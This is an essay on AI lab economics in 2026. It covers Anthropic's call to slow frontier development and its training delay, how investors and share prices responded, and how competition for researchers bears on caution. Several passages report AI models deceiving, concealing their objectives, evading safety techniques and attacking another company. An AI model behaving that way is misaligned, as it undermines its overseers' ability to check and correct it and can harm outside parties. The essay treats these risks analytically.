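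### A call to slow down together

On 12 September, less than a month after OpenAI announced its pause, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he proposed that labs slow down, though not that they stop training. He thought slowing down had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how dangerous models would behave. By 2026 models could deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so they were worth studying. He argued that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger.

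Admitting outside evaluators was the only step Anthropic took alone. Amodei warned that some of the coordination labs in democratic countries needed to set common limits was legally difficult and would need government support. A further step would require governments to reach an understanding with authoritarian states and find ways to check that everyone complied.

The race model shows why a lab might sincerely want a joint limit that it would not adopt alone. Two hostile teams that do not know their capabilities each have a safety level of 0.5 and a 50% chance of winning, so each expects a payoff of 0.25. If both agreed on full safety, their chances of winning would stay the same and each team's expected payoff would double to 0.5. But either team could then gain by secretly cutting its safety a little. The agreement holds only if each team can check the other, which is why Amodei put the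 evaluators first.

Trent (2026) reported in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that Altman, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all agreed to the proposal within hours. They risked little by agreeing, because a joint limit binds nobody until all the parties have accepted it. Trent suspected that the proposal would protect the companies already in the lead. That suspicion is reasonable, because a shared speed limit tends to keep companies in their current order, but it applies to almost any such limit, including one that is badly needed.

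### What Anthropic then did alone

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed the call by describing measures that Anthropic had taken without waiting for an agreement. The company had postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), Amodei called the delay very substantial in so close a race and insisted that no incident had prompted it. The Straits Times reported that the company had used the time to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that it had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

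If Amodei's account is right, the training delay is a purer case of caution despite rivals than OpenAI's pauses, because no accident forced it. Appendix A does not appear to have required it either, so Anthropic used the freedom to pause it had spelled out in April. But the account comes from the company itself, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the delay Anthropic would have needed anyway to secure its systems. OpenAI's pauses may also have reduced the competitive disadvantage of delaying, because a leading rival had lost several weeks of training.

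Anthropic's new waiting period reflects both caution and adaptation to competition. To stop models from building better successors faster than people can check them, Amodei proposed a law that would bar a lab from using a significantly more capable model to improve future models until 60 to 90 days had passed, or longer if a qualified agency decided so. Anthropic itself will wait 14 days, as an experiment it may extend, although no rival has agreed to do the same. It will not yet adopt alone the additional 46 to 76 days that Amodei thinks safety requires, though some of that gap may reflect a wish to try a new rule on a small scale.

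Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considered 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He supposed that six more generations of models would bring AI to the point where Anthropic could no longer stop it. Six 14-day waits would delay that point by only 84 days, even if all progress stopped during each wait. He also rejected the condition, arguing that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay doing so, whatever competitors do.

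Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected to the strategy behind the condition. Anthropic tries to stay in front partly so that other labs will copy its safety practices, but this encourages them to race too. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field and that a lab can still set an example from behind, though with less influence. He maintains that the influence gained by leading is worth the acceleration. If he is wrong, Anthropic has a much weaker reason for not falling behind and a much weaker case for making longer waits depend on its rivals.

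On Häggström's assumptions, waits of 60 to 90 days would gain 12 to 18 months. A lab that adopted them alone could lose a lead the size of the usual gap between American labs within one or two generations of models. The actual loss would be smaller, because its researchers could keep working with older models during each wait, but nobody outside the labs knows by how much. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic intends to publish a fuller policy proposal on the pace of development in January, when it also expects to start training its delayed model.

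## What funders have rewarded and punished at AI labs

Anthropic and OpenAI both held back some of their work in 2026 while relying on outside funding. If funders punish caution, a careful lab's valuation should fall, it should struggle to raise new money, or its shareholders should complain. The record is short because Anthropic's shares have traded publicly only since 19 November 2026 and OpenAI had not yet listed its own. In nearly every episode, other news arrived at about the same time, so a change in price rarely has one obvious cause.

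### Bills that only growth can pay

Anthropic has so far used little of what its funders gave it. Mowshowitz calculated that it had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion, and that it had a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. It needs more money to meet its spending commitments. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), a compilation of other outlets' reports, puts these at about $900 billion in September. Mowshowitz estimated $800 billion for compute, and the higher figure may include other spending. One agreement, for up to $120.5 billion through 2029, is to rent compute from SpaceX, a competitor that builds its own frontier models.

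Anthropic raised $119.5 billion in its first sale of shares to the public, including the extra shares the underwriters took up, according to Dina's *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn* (2026). Together with the money already on hand, that makes about $250 billion and leaves some $650 billion of the commitments uncovered. Revenue was running at about $81 billion a year at the end of October, according to *美股异动｜Anthropic大涨近9% 重回100美元/股上方* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. At that rate, the uncovered part equals about eight years of sales.

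Commitments like these can leave a lab short of money if its growth slows. Suppose a lab earns $80 billion a year and has promised to spend $150 billion on compute in the year after next. If its revenue grows by 50% a year, it will have $180 billion by then and can pay. If caution cuts its growth to 25%, it will have $125 billion and must find another $25 billion for compute, plus the money for salaries. The lab is still growing fast, but it now needs its funders' goodwill just when its results look disappointing.

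OpenAI is closer to that position. It had revenue of $10 billion and an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). It spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned. Anthropic's adjusted operating margin in the same quarter was 11%, according to figures Mowshowitz cites. If investors dislike a delay, a lab that covers its running costs can put off its next fundraising for much longer than one that loses more than $10 billion a quarter.

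### Funders who are also suppliers

Some of the labs' largest funders also earn money from the computing that labs use. Oreskovic (2026) reported in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share* that seven partners, including Google and the chipmaker Nvidia, agreed to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's non-voting shares at the IPO price. Google rents computing power to Anthropic, and Nvidia makes chips that labs use.

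Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a lab, the lab spends it all on the chipmaker's products, and the chipmaker keeps 70 cents of each dollar after production costs. The chipmaker gets $7 billion back and still owns the shares. If the lab delays training its next model by a year, the chipmaker waits a year for the $7 billion, even if the delay doesn't hurt the lab's prospects. A funder that owned only the shares would not have this reason to dislike the delay.

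Cloud companies have more mixed interests in how fast AI labs move. AiSeek reports that the platforms of Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Microsoft generated about 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, so these companies gain when Anthropic has better models to sell. But they also have to build the data centres, and a slower race would let them build fewer.

### What the prospectus told investors about safety

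A company selling shares in the United States has to warn buyers about important risks. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October, was the first such document from a company whose main business is frontier models. By Nolan's count, about 94 of its roughly 300 pages describe threats to the business, some of which also threaten the public. Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and said that people inside the company share this concern.

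Some of the warnings concern Anthropic's ability to supervise its own technology. Its models do a growing share of its coding and research, including safety research, so a model with the wrong goals could undermine that work. The models have also become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives. Anthropic said its ability to measure whether they behave as intended "may decline as a result".

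These passages describe what may happen if safety fails. Investors can learn more about how caution can hurt a company from Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, or Pentagon. The department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the government use its models for every lawful purpose. In August a federal district court largely sided with the company, ruling that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech. In September a divided appeals panel upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The prospectus warns of "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends. Customers might also delay purchases and demand extra protection in their contracts.

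The dispute, which became public in February 2026, has not stopped Anthropic from growing. Oreskovic reports revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of that year, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. Anthropic may still have lost contracts, since revenue could have grown thirteenfold despite billions of dollars in lost sales. A slower-growing lab that refused the same condition might have been in serious trouble. The case also involves political retaliation by a customer, which is different from investors or buyers deciding that a careful product is worse.

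Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's prospectus played down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, because the company wanted to sound as normal as possible while still claiming a grand mission. On his reading, Anthropic told investors that it would admit outside evaluators but would not slow its progress unless the whole industry did. If he is right, Anthropic's managers expected investors to dislike expensive caution. That is evidence about what the managers believed, and such beliefs can change a company's behaviour even if they are mistaken.

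Amodei has since described the company's past differently, writing in his November essay that Anthropic had at many points given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of its mission. The passage gives no figures for these sacrifices, and he has an interest in making them sound large to critics and bearable to shareholders.

### How to isolate a price reaction

Economists measure investors' reaction to a piece of news with an event study. They estimate how much a share would have moved that day without the news, given what the rest of the market did, and subtract this from how much it did move:

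abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

Here b measures how strongly the share usually follows the market, and a is the share's average daily return when the market is flat. Analysts estimate both from past prices, usually over several months. Suppose a is zero and b is 1.5, so a lab's shares tend to move 1.5% for every 1% move in the market. If the lab announces a delay on a day when the market rises 1% and its shares fall 2%, the expected return is 1.5% and the abnormal return is −3.5%.

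That figure measures the reaction to the delay only if the announcement surprised investors and nothing else important happened to the company that day. It also has to be large compared with the share's normal daily movements. If the abnormal return is typically about 2% in either direction on days without news, economists would usually want one above 4% before ruling out chance. They can reduce the noise by averaging many similar events, but frontier labs have made only a handful of costly safety decisions.

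An unlisted lab has no daily share price. Its valuation changes when it raises money, and its funding rounds may be months apart. The lab chooses when to raise and will tend to do so after good news, so its funding history shows fewer setbacks than a share price would. Investors in private rounds may also get special rights, such as being repaid before other shareholders if the company fails, and these can make the headline valuation overstate what ordinary shares are worth.

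The share prices of listed companies that own labs are a poor substitute, because Google and Meta earn most of their money from other businesses. If a lab makes up a tenth of its parent's value and a delay makes the lab worth 10% less, the parent's shares should fall by 1%, which is hard to distinguish from normal daily movements. Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, offer another indirect measure. Mowshowitz used them to estimate that Anthropic's expected value fell by about 4% when its third-quarter revenue came out. Revenue had grown 45% in three months, which suggests that investors had expected even faster growth.

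### Holding back Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Because criminals could have used it too, Anthropic gave access only to a limited group of organisations, so that they could repair their systems first. This was a clear case of caution, since Anthropic gave up immediate sales.

Investors do not seem to have penalized Anthropic for restricting sales of Mythos. The company raised $30 billion in February at a valuation of $380 billion, and its flotation in November valued it at $1.5 trillion. But revenue also grew extremely fast over those nine months, and an event study cannot isolate the effect of one decision over a period that long. Investors might have valued the company even more highly if it had sold Mythos to everyone.

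Investors also learned from the decision that the lab had built a remarkably capable model, since it withheld the model for being too good at breaking into computers. They could have disliked the restriction and still raised their estimate of the company. A lab that delayed a mediocre model for safety reasons would be a better test of whether investors punish caution.

### OpenAI's growth around its pause

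OpenAI's shareholders were reportedly disappointed with its growth around the time of its August pause, when it held back some kinds of training for two weeks after its models had attacked another company. Their disappointment doesn't show that they were punishing caution. OpenAI could still sell its existing models, so the pause could hardly have reduced that month's sales. Any commercial cost would appear later, when a new model arrived late.

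The quarter's results did not suggest that pausing had hurt the company much. The Next Web reported that revenue had almost tripled in a year. Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic had struggled in the quarter compared with OpenAI and others, partly because customers disliked several of its recent models while OpenAI's Astra was impressive. OpenAI had slowed work on Astra in August. At least in that quarter, customers seem to have cared more about a model's quality than about a delay of a few weeks.

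The autumn was less encouraging for OpenAI. Its annualised revenue, or monthly revenue multiplied by twelve, was about $50 billion at the end of November and had barely changed in two months, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). The company replied that it was growing rapidly. Many outlets had reported a higher figure, $70 billion, in September, but Axios' *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026) explained that someone had adjusted it upwards to count sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. Shareholders who believed the higher figure could therefore have been disappointed in October even if OpenAI had lost no customers.

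The pauses might have contributed to the flat autumn by delaying improvements, but so might competitors' new models or customers' budgets, and these figures can't be used to separate the causes. Shareholders who complain about growth put pressure on a lab whatever caused the slowdown, because its managers know that a longer pause would make the next figures worse.

### Chip shares on 14 September

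Amodei published his call for the industry to slow down on Saturday 12 September 2026, when American stock exchanges were closed. On Monday morning, investors could trade on it for the first time. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, recorded the moves in the first two hours:

| | Change on the morning of 14 September |
|---|---|
| Philadelphia Semiconductor Index (chip companies) | almost −6% |
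| Intel, AMD and Marvell (chips) | −5% to −6% |
| Nvidia (chips) | more than −3% |
| Amazon (cloud) | about −1.6% |
| Meta (social media and AI) | about +1.4% |
| Microsoft (cloud) | +1.6% |
| Alphabet (search, cloud and AI) | almost +2% |

Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, explained that chipmakers earn money when others build data centres. If progress slows, Microsoft, Amazon and Google can stop building and use what they already have, so their revenue may keep rising while their spending falls. Luria compared this to what happened after the pandemic, when Amazon built fewer warehouses and ended up with much more cash. On this view, chip suppliers have a strong interest in speed, while some of the labs' richest backers could benefit from a slowdown that applied to everybody.

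Another analyst, Dan Ives, had a different explanation for why Meta might gain: it and other developers could catch up if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down. The rise in Meta's share price fits both explanations, but they have different implications for the claim about selection. In Luria's account, the cloud companies profit from shared restraint, while in Ives's, Meta profits by pressing ahead while more careful developers slow down.

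Investors also had other reasons to sell that morning. Oil was above $108 a barrel, the interest rate on ten-year US government bonds had reached 5%, and traders expected the central bank to raise rates that week. Bad news for the whole economy would not normally lift Alphabet and Microsoft while chip shares sank. But higher borrowing costs could have produced some of the same split, because they hurt companies that depend on others' construction projects more than they hurt companies with plenty of cash. Chip shares also tend to swing more than the market does, and these prices come from a single morning, which is a small sample.

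Luria doubted that the labs were slowing down, since none had announced a halt to training. If many investors agreed, share prices were reacting to only a small chance of a slowdown, and a real one would move them much more. The episode is better evidence about which funders would lose from a joint slowdown than about how they would treat one careful lab. Anthropic, whose chief executive had made the proposal, had no public share price at the time.

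### A flotation above the expected price

On 18 November Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, above the range of $70 to $78 it had first indicated. Oreskovic reported that it had also increased the number on offer from 825 million to 980 million. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that the sale raised a record $81.3 billion from the public. Investors who had access to 94 pages of warnings were willing to pay more than Anthropic had first asked and to buy more shares.

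On the same day, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first (The Next Web, *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*, 2026). The organisers also criticised Anthropic for dropping its promise to pause in February. If investors had been paying extra for a reputation for safety, this criticism should have made them less enthusiastic.

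There is no sign that it did, but the flotation can't settle the question. An event study needs a price from before the news, and Anthropic had no public price on 17 November. Its bankers had also spent weeks collecting orders, and many investors would have decided before the statement appeared. The February decision was already known by then. An investor who wanted speed might even have found the criticism reassuring.

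*Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reports that the shares closed just above $97 on their first day, a gain of 17%, even though American share indexes fell to seven-month lows. Companies usually price their shares somewhat below what the market will pay, so first-day gains are common. Jay Ritter, an economist at the University of Florida who keeps records of American IPOs, puts the average since 1980 at about 19%, slightly more than Anthropic's gain.

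The enthusiasm faded the next day, when Anthropic's shares traded at around $86, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic stock teeters close to IPO price in second day of trading*. Shares in other AI companies were also falling, and BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) noted that the IPO had failed to revive interest in the industry. The following week Anthropic's shares dropped to $73.85, 11% below the IPO price. Nothing connects this fall to caution, since Anthropic had not yet announced its delay.

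### The delay of 30 November

Eleven days after its listing, Anthropic announced the six-week training delay and the other measures in Amodei's second essay. This is the closest so far to a proper test of whether markets punish caution, because a listed lab held back without waiting for its rivals. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) also reported that more than 100 technical staff were moving to alignment, security and safeguards work, including several people who had led capabilities work. Some product launches had also slipped while the company improved the filters that detect misuse. The day before the announcement, Google DeepMind had credited its recent progress partly to AI that helps improve AI, so at least one rival was not holding back.

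Anthropic's shares rose 15.86% that day. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026) give the figures for a rough event study. Since Anthropic had been listed for so short a time, nobody could estimate b reliably, so the table shows the result if its shares usually move as much as the Nasdaq Composite index (b = 1) or twice as much (b = 2), with a set to zero:

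| | Anthropic | Nasdaq Composite | Abnormal return, b = 1 | Abnormal return, b = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friday 27 November | +10.98% | +2.31% | +8.67% | +6.36% |
| Monday 30 November | +15.86% | +1.45% | +14.41% | +12.96% |

The delay is very unlikely to have caused the rise in the second row, which added well over $100 billion to the company's value. The shares had already jumped on the previous trading day, before the announcement. On Monday they were up 8.85% within twenty minutes of the opening, more than half of the day's gain, and 金融界 attributed the rise to rumours that November's revenue had been better than expected. BNN Bloomberg posted Reuters' report on the waiting period only after 3 p.m. in New York, less than an hour before trading ended, though some investors may have read the essay earlier.

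AiSeek describes another rumour, that Anthropic was about to announce that its technology had broken a powerful form of encryption. Such a breakthrough would have indicated exceptional capability. The rumour lasted for days, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Hit Record Intraday High as Some Cybersecurity Stocks Rise* (2026) shows that investors were still weighing news about encryption on 3 December, when Anthropic's shares reached $123.18.

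The rest of the industry was recovering too. Moadel (2026) calculated in *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week* that Anthropic's shares rose 34% in the week to 2 December. Shares in CoreWeave and Nebius, which sell computing power to AI developers, rose 23% and 18%, so Anthropic beat their average by only about 13 percentage points. If investors had taken the delay as the start of a general slowdown, CoreWeave and Nebius should have suffered, much as chipmakers did in September.

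Swings in Anthropic's share price could easily have hidden a modest penalty for the delay. If investors expected all of Anthropic's future profits to arrive six weeks late and wanted a return of 10% a year, the company would be worth about 1.1% less to them. Its shares had moved by more than 10% on three of their first seven trading days, so nobody could have told a reaction of that size apart from the usual swings. The delay would cause a noticeable fall only if investors believed it would make Anthropic lose customers permanently.

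The evidence rules out a panic. If investors had thought that falling six weeks behind would finish a lab, they would have sold heavily regardless of the rumours about revenue. Instead, the shares closed at $106.45, a record at the time. By 2 December, according to Moadel, 14 of the 17 analysts covering the company recommended buying the shares, and their average forecast was $131.

*«أنثروبيك» تهبط بأكثر من 7% مع اتساع الضغوط على أسهم الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), in the Emirati newspaper البيان, reported that Anthropic's shares closed at $126 on 4 December, 52% above the flotation price, and fell by about 7% during trading on 7 December. The newspaper linked the fall partly to Amodei's remarks that neither Anthropic nor the American industry should stop development without a verifiable global agreement that included China. The shares rose on the day he announced a delay and fell after he argued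 against a longer one. This is poor evidence that investors wanted Anthropic to stop, because they were also worried about the cost of data centres and about 303 million shares that existing holders could sell from 15 December.

### What investors paid for a promise to wait

Safe Superintelligence asked investors from the beginning to accept restraint. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, started the company in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They promised to build a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than people, and to sell nothing until they had done so. They wrote in their founding statement that this would keep their work "insulated from short-term commercial pressures".

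Investors backed the company's promise before it had a product. It raised $1 billion in September 2024 at a reported valuation of $5 billion, when it had about ten employees. In April 2025, still without any sales, it raised another $2 billion at a reported $32 billion, more than six times the earlier valuation. The investors included Alphabet and Nvidia, which both sell computing power.

This counts against the idea that funders always desert a lab that doesn't chase revenue. But Safe Superintelligence promised to delay only sales. The same founding statement said it would advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead. An investor could read that as a plan to reach a hugely valuable technology sooner, without the distraction of customers. Sutskever's reputation as a researcher also made the company unusual, and investors had little other information.

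The $3 billion the company raised in those two rounds was small by the standards of frontier labs, less than a third of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Funders could afford to lose that money, and nobody had yet asked them to pay for a frontier-sized training run that a lab might then decide not to use. The company also faced other pressures. Meta tried to buy it in 2025 and then hired Gross. Later that year, Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the company might release something earlier than planned, partly because people would understand powerful AI better if they could see it.

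The public record also mostly covers companies that succeeded. Safe Superintelligence is famous because it found backers. A less celebrated researcher who made the same promise and raised no money would probably never appear in the news, so it is impossible to say how many there have been.

### Whether investors have really been tested

Some evidence suggests that funders penalise caution. Shares in chip companies, which are important backers of the labs, fell when a joint slowdown became more likely. OpenAI's shareholders complained about growth, and Anthropic's prospectus describes one safety position as a risk to its sales. But the clearest examples of caution by a single lab, the restricted release of Mythos and the delay in November, had no visible effect on Anthropic's ability to raise money or on its share price. Any penalty was too small to distinguish from the effects of other events.

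Anthropic's success could instead mean that investors reward a reputation for safety as long as the lab also leads. Businesses may prefer a supplier they trust, and Amodei argues that customers sometimes push other labs to copy Anthropic's practices. When Anthropic's models compared badly with its rivals' in the third quarter, its growth slowed and its expected value fell despite its reputation, which suggests that the lab does have to lead. It is harder to show that investors reward the reputation itself. Anthropic has been both unusually safety-minded and unusually good at making models, and its revenue growth would explain a high valuation even if no investor cared about safety. Similarly, investors in the banks with the best-performing shares in 2006 may have been rewarding profits without any view on the risks behind them.

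The best explanation is that investors have rarely had to respond to one lab taking costly precautions alone. OpenAI's pauses lasted weeks, and the first followed an attack that would have alarmed any board. Anthropic's waiting period is 14 days. It delayed training after raising $119.5 billion, so it did not have to ask anyone for money at the time.

The shortage of examples may itself be a result of pressure from funders. A manager who expects investors to punish a year's delay will not propose one, so the share price will never show the punishment. If Mowshowitz is right that Anthropic played down its willingness to make sacrifices for safety when it was selling shares, its managers may have expected such a punishment. But they may instead have doubted, as Amodei says, that a long delay by one lab would make anyone safer, in which case investors were not the reason.

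A much better test would be a lab that held back for many months, fell behind a rival's models and then had to raise money for compute. Investors would have to decide whether to finance a careful company that was no longer in the lead. Anthropic has said it will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on security and alignment by January, so a longer test is possible. However, the company would start that test with more cash than almost any other firm has ever raised.

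## How the market for researchers bears on caution

A lab with $250 billion can survive disappointing its investors for a while, but it can't easily replace the people who train its models. Few people can do this work, and rival labs will pay a great deal to hire them. Competition for staff could make the whole industry safer if researchers prefer careful employers, but if they prefer employers that move fast, a careful lab may lose them long before it runs short of money.

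Economists have studied a similar question in banking, where traders and managers often moved between firms in the years before 2008. Two theories from that work predict that competition for talent increases risk.

### Leaving before the risk shows

*Seeking Alpha* (Acharya, Pagano and Volpin, 2016) models managers who can change employers before anyone, including the managers themselves, knows how able they are. Able managers earn high returns without exposing the firm to large losses, while less able ones can earn the same returns only by taking risks that show up later. An employer learns a manager's ability for certain only if the manager stays until a project ends.

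Suppose that half of all managers are able. A difficult project earns $1 million under an able manager and nothing under a less able one, while a routine project earns $200,000 on average whoever runs it. Firms compete so hard for managers that they pay each one the full amount they expect that manager's project to earn. At first every manager gets a difficult project, which earns $500,000 on average.

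If a manager stays until the project ends, everyone learns whether that manager is able. An able manager can then earn $1 million, and a less able one moves to routine work for $200,000. If the manager leaves early, somebody else finishes the project, and the result is weaker evidence of the first manager's ability. Suppose there is only a 20% chance that the result still reflects that ability. Success then raises the estimated chance that the first manager is able from 50% to 60%, and failure lowers it to 40%.

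| | Later pay if the project succeeds | Later pay if it fails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager stays to the end | $1,000,000 | $200,000 | $600,000 |
| Manager leaves early | $600,000 | $400,000 | $500,000 |

Managers who are cautious about their own careers can cause their firms to take more risk. Those who dislike risk enough will leave early, accepting $100,000 less on average to avoid the chance of ending up with $200,000. If they all leave early, firms don't learn who is less able and keep giving everyone difficult projects, half of which fail. If nobody could leave, an employer could learn who is less able, give each manager suitable work and pay them all $600,000.

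In a lab, the equivalent might be a researcher who speeds up training with a method that also makes the model more likely to deceive its users. The researcher looks brilliant until the flaw appears. If they have joined a rival by then, they can blame whoever took over, and the rival has hired them for the speedup without knowing about the flaw. Acharya and colleagues found that leaving hides more when results depend less on one person, so the problem could be worse in the large teams that train frontier models.

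The theory fits dangers that emerge slowly better than ordinary flaws. Labs release models every few months, so many mistakes appear while the people responsible are still there. The theory also concerns differences in ability rather than in willingness to be careful. Moving between employers can also help people end up where they are most productive, and Acharya and colleagues showed that this benefit can outweigh the harm.

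### Paying for measurable work

*Bonus Culture* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2016) models staff who divide their effort between output that their employer can measure, such as sales, and work that it can't, such as managing risks and helping colleagues. They do some of the unmeasured work out of pride or loyalty, but they do less of it when the bonus for output rises.

Firms could keep bonuses moderate, but they also use pay to attract productive people, and applicants know more about their own ability than an employer does. Suppose an able engineer produces ten units of output a year and a less able one produces six, each worth $100,000 to the firm. The firm could offer either of these contracts:

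| | Able engineer earns | Less able engineer earns |
|---|---|---|
| $500,000 salary plus $50,000 a unit | $1,000,000 | $800,000 |
| No salary, $100,000 a unit | $1,000,000 | $600,000 |

An able engineer earns the same under both contracts. But the one with a salary also attracts less able engineers, and the firm loses $200,000 on each because they produce only $600,000. The firm can keep them away by cutting the salary and raising the bonus. If it paid everyone an average wage, it would lose its best engineers to competitors. In the full model, bonuses rise slightly less than in this example because firms also lose money when engineers neglect unmeasured work. Bonuses still rise above the level that would be best for firms and staff together.

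Bénabou and Tirole find that total welfare is highest when competition is moderate, so they don't recommend eliminating it. A single employer would give its less able staff too little reward for output. In the simplest version of their model, a cap on bonuses solves the problem of too much competition, but firms might respond with perks that are even more wasteful.

Labs can measure benchmark scores and launch dates more easily than how carefully a researcher reads training logs or how often they warn a colleague that a result looks too good. A rival that wants to poach a researcher can see which famous models they worked on, but not which accidents they prevented. This is less of a problem for safety researchers, because rivals can read their published papers. Labs also pay much of their staff's income in shares, whose value depends on the whole company.

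### Pay in shares

According to *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay*, which cites *The Wall Street Journal*, OpenAI has offered more stock-based pay than its competitors and let new employees' stock vest sooner, so they can leave earlier without losing it. OpenAI has also paid bonuses of up to $1.5 million to people who stay.

Shares give a lab's staff much the same interest in its valuation as its investors have. A researcher with $10 million of shares would lose $100,000 on paper if a short delay lowered the lab's value by 1%, and $5 million if a long pause halved it. That researcher might still support the pause, but would have a personal reason to hope it is unnecessary. Shares also give staff a reason to fear accidents, but the most they can lose on their shares is what the shares are worth, while a catastrophe could do far more harm to outsiders.

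### The staff revolt at OpenAI

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, the company's largest investor, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

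OpenAI employees had been about to sell shares to outside investors at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion, roughly three times its valuation in a sale earlier that year. The sale would probably have collapsed if most of the staff had left, so employees who planned to sell had a financial reason to want Altman back.

It is impossible to tell how much this mattered. Some staff were loyal to Altman, and many were angry that the board had not explained itself. Others may have thought that a mass move to Microsoft would make AI less safe. Signing also carried little risk, because Microsoft had promised everyone a job and nearly all their colleagues were signing. Even Ilya Sutskever signed, though as a board member he had voted to remove Altman. Comparing employees who had shares to sell with those who didn't might help, but only a few dozen people did not sign, so there is little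 difference in behavior to explain.

It is also unclear whether the dispute was about caution. After a review, the law firm WilmerHale concluded in March 2024 that the board had acted because it no longer trusted Altman, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Staff can overturn a board's decision by threatening to leave together, but it is much less certain whether they would do so to prevent a delay.

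### Who stays and who leaves

Two companies have tracked staff at the labs. SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, used LinkedIn profiles to calculate how many employees stayed at a company for at least two years. The figures cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023, according to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*. Zeki Data, a British company, used public information to follow 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*.

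| | Still there after two years (SignalFire) | Hires per departure in 2025 (Zeki) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | 22 |
| Google DeepMind | 78% | not given for 2025 |
| OpenAI | 67% | 5.7 |
| Meta | 64% (whole company) | 3 |

According to Zeki, Google DeepMind hired about 12 people for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but only about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. Of the people who left in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

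Fast growth makes these ratios look better, because a company that hires many people has many arrivals for each departure. Zeki's figures suggest that growth isn't the whole explanation. Since 2022, research and engineering staff have grown by about 152% a year at Anthropic and 97% at OpenAI. If both grew at those rates in 2025, departures equalled about 4% of average staff numbers at Anthropic and 14% at OpenAI.

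SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than the reverse, and nearly eleven times more likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic than the reverse. The labs' different sizes may explain part of this. If one lab has five times as many staff as another and each loses 1% of its staff to the other, five people will move to the smaller lab for each one who moves the other way. SignalFire attributed Anthropic's success to its culture, the freedom it gives researchers and the popularity of its models among programmers, and did not mention safety.

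In the summer of 2025, Meta tried to recruit a leading research team with offers that reportedly reached $100 million. Altman said none of OpenAI's best people had accepted. Keenable's *Frontier AI Researcher Moves Since 2025* lists thirteen researchers who joined Meta in June, including all three members of OpenAI's Zurich office. It counts 41 publicly reported moves between frontier labs from January 2025 to August 2026, of which 24 were to Meta. The press mostly covers well-known researchers, so the list provides little evidence about ordinary staff.

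Amodei also said that many of his employees had turned Meta down (Burleigh, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says his employees are refusing Zuckerberg's $100 million payout*). He refused to match Meta's offers because he thought it would be unfair to equally good colleagues who had received no offer. Entrepreneur's *'We Don't Negotiate'* reported that he thought Meta had hired fewer people from Anthropic than from other labs.

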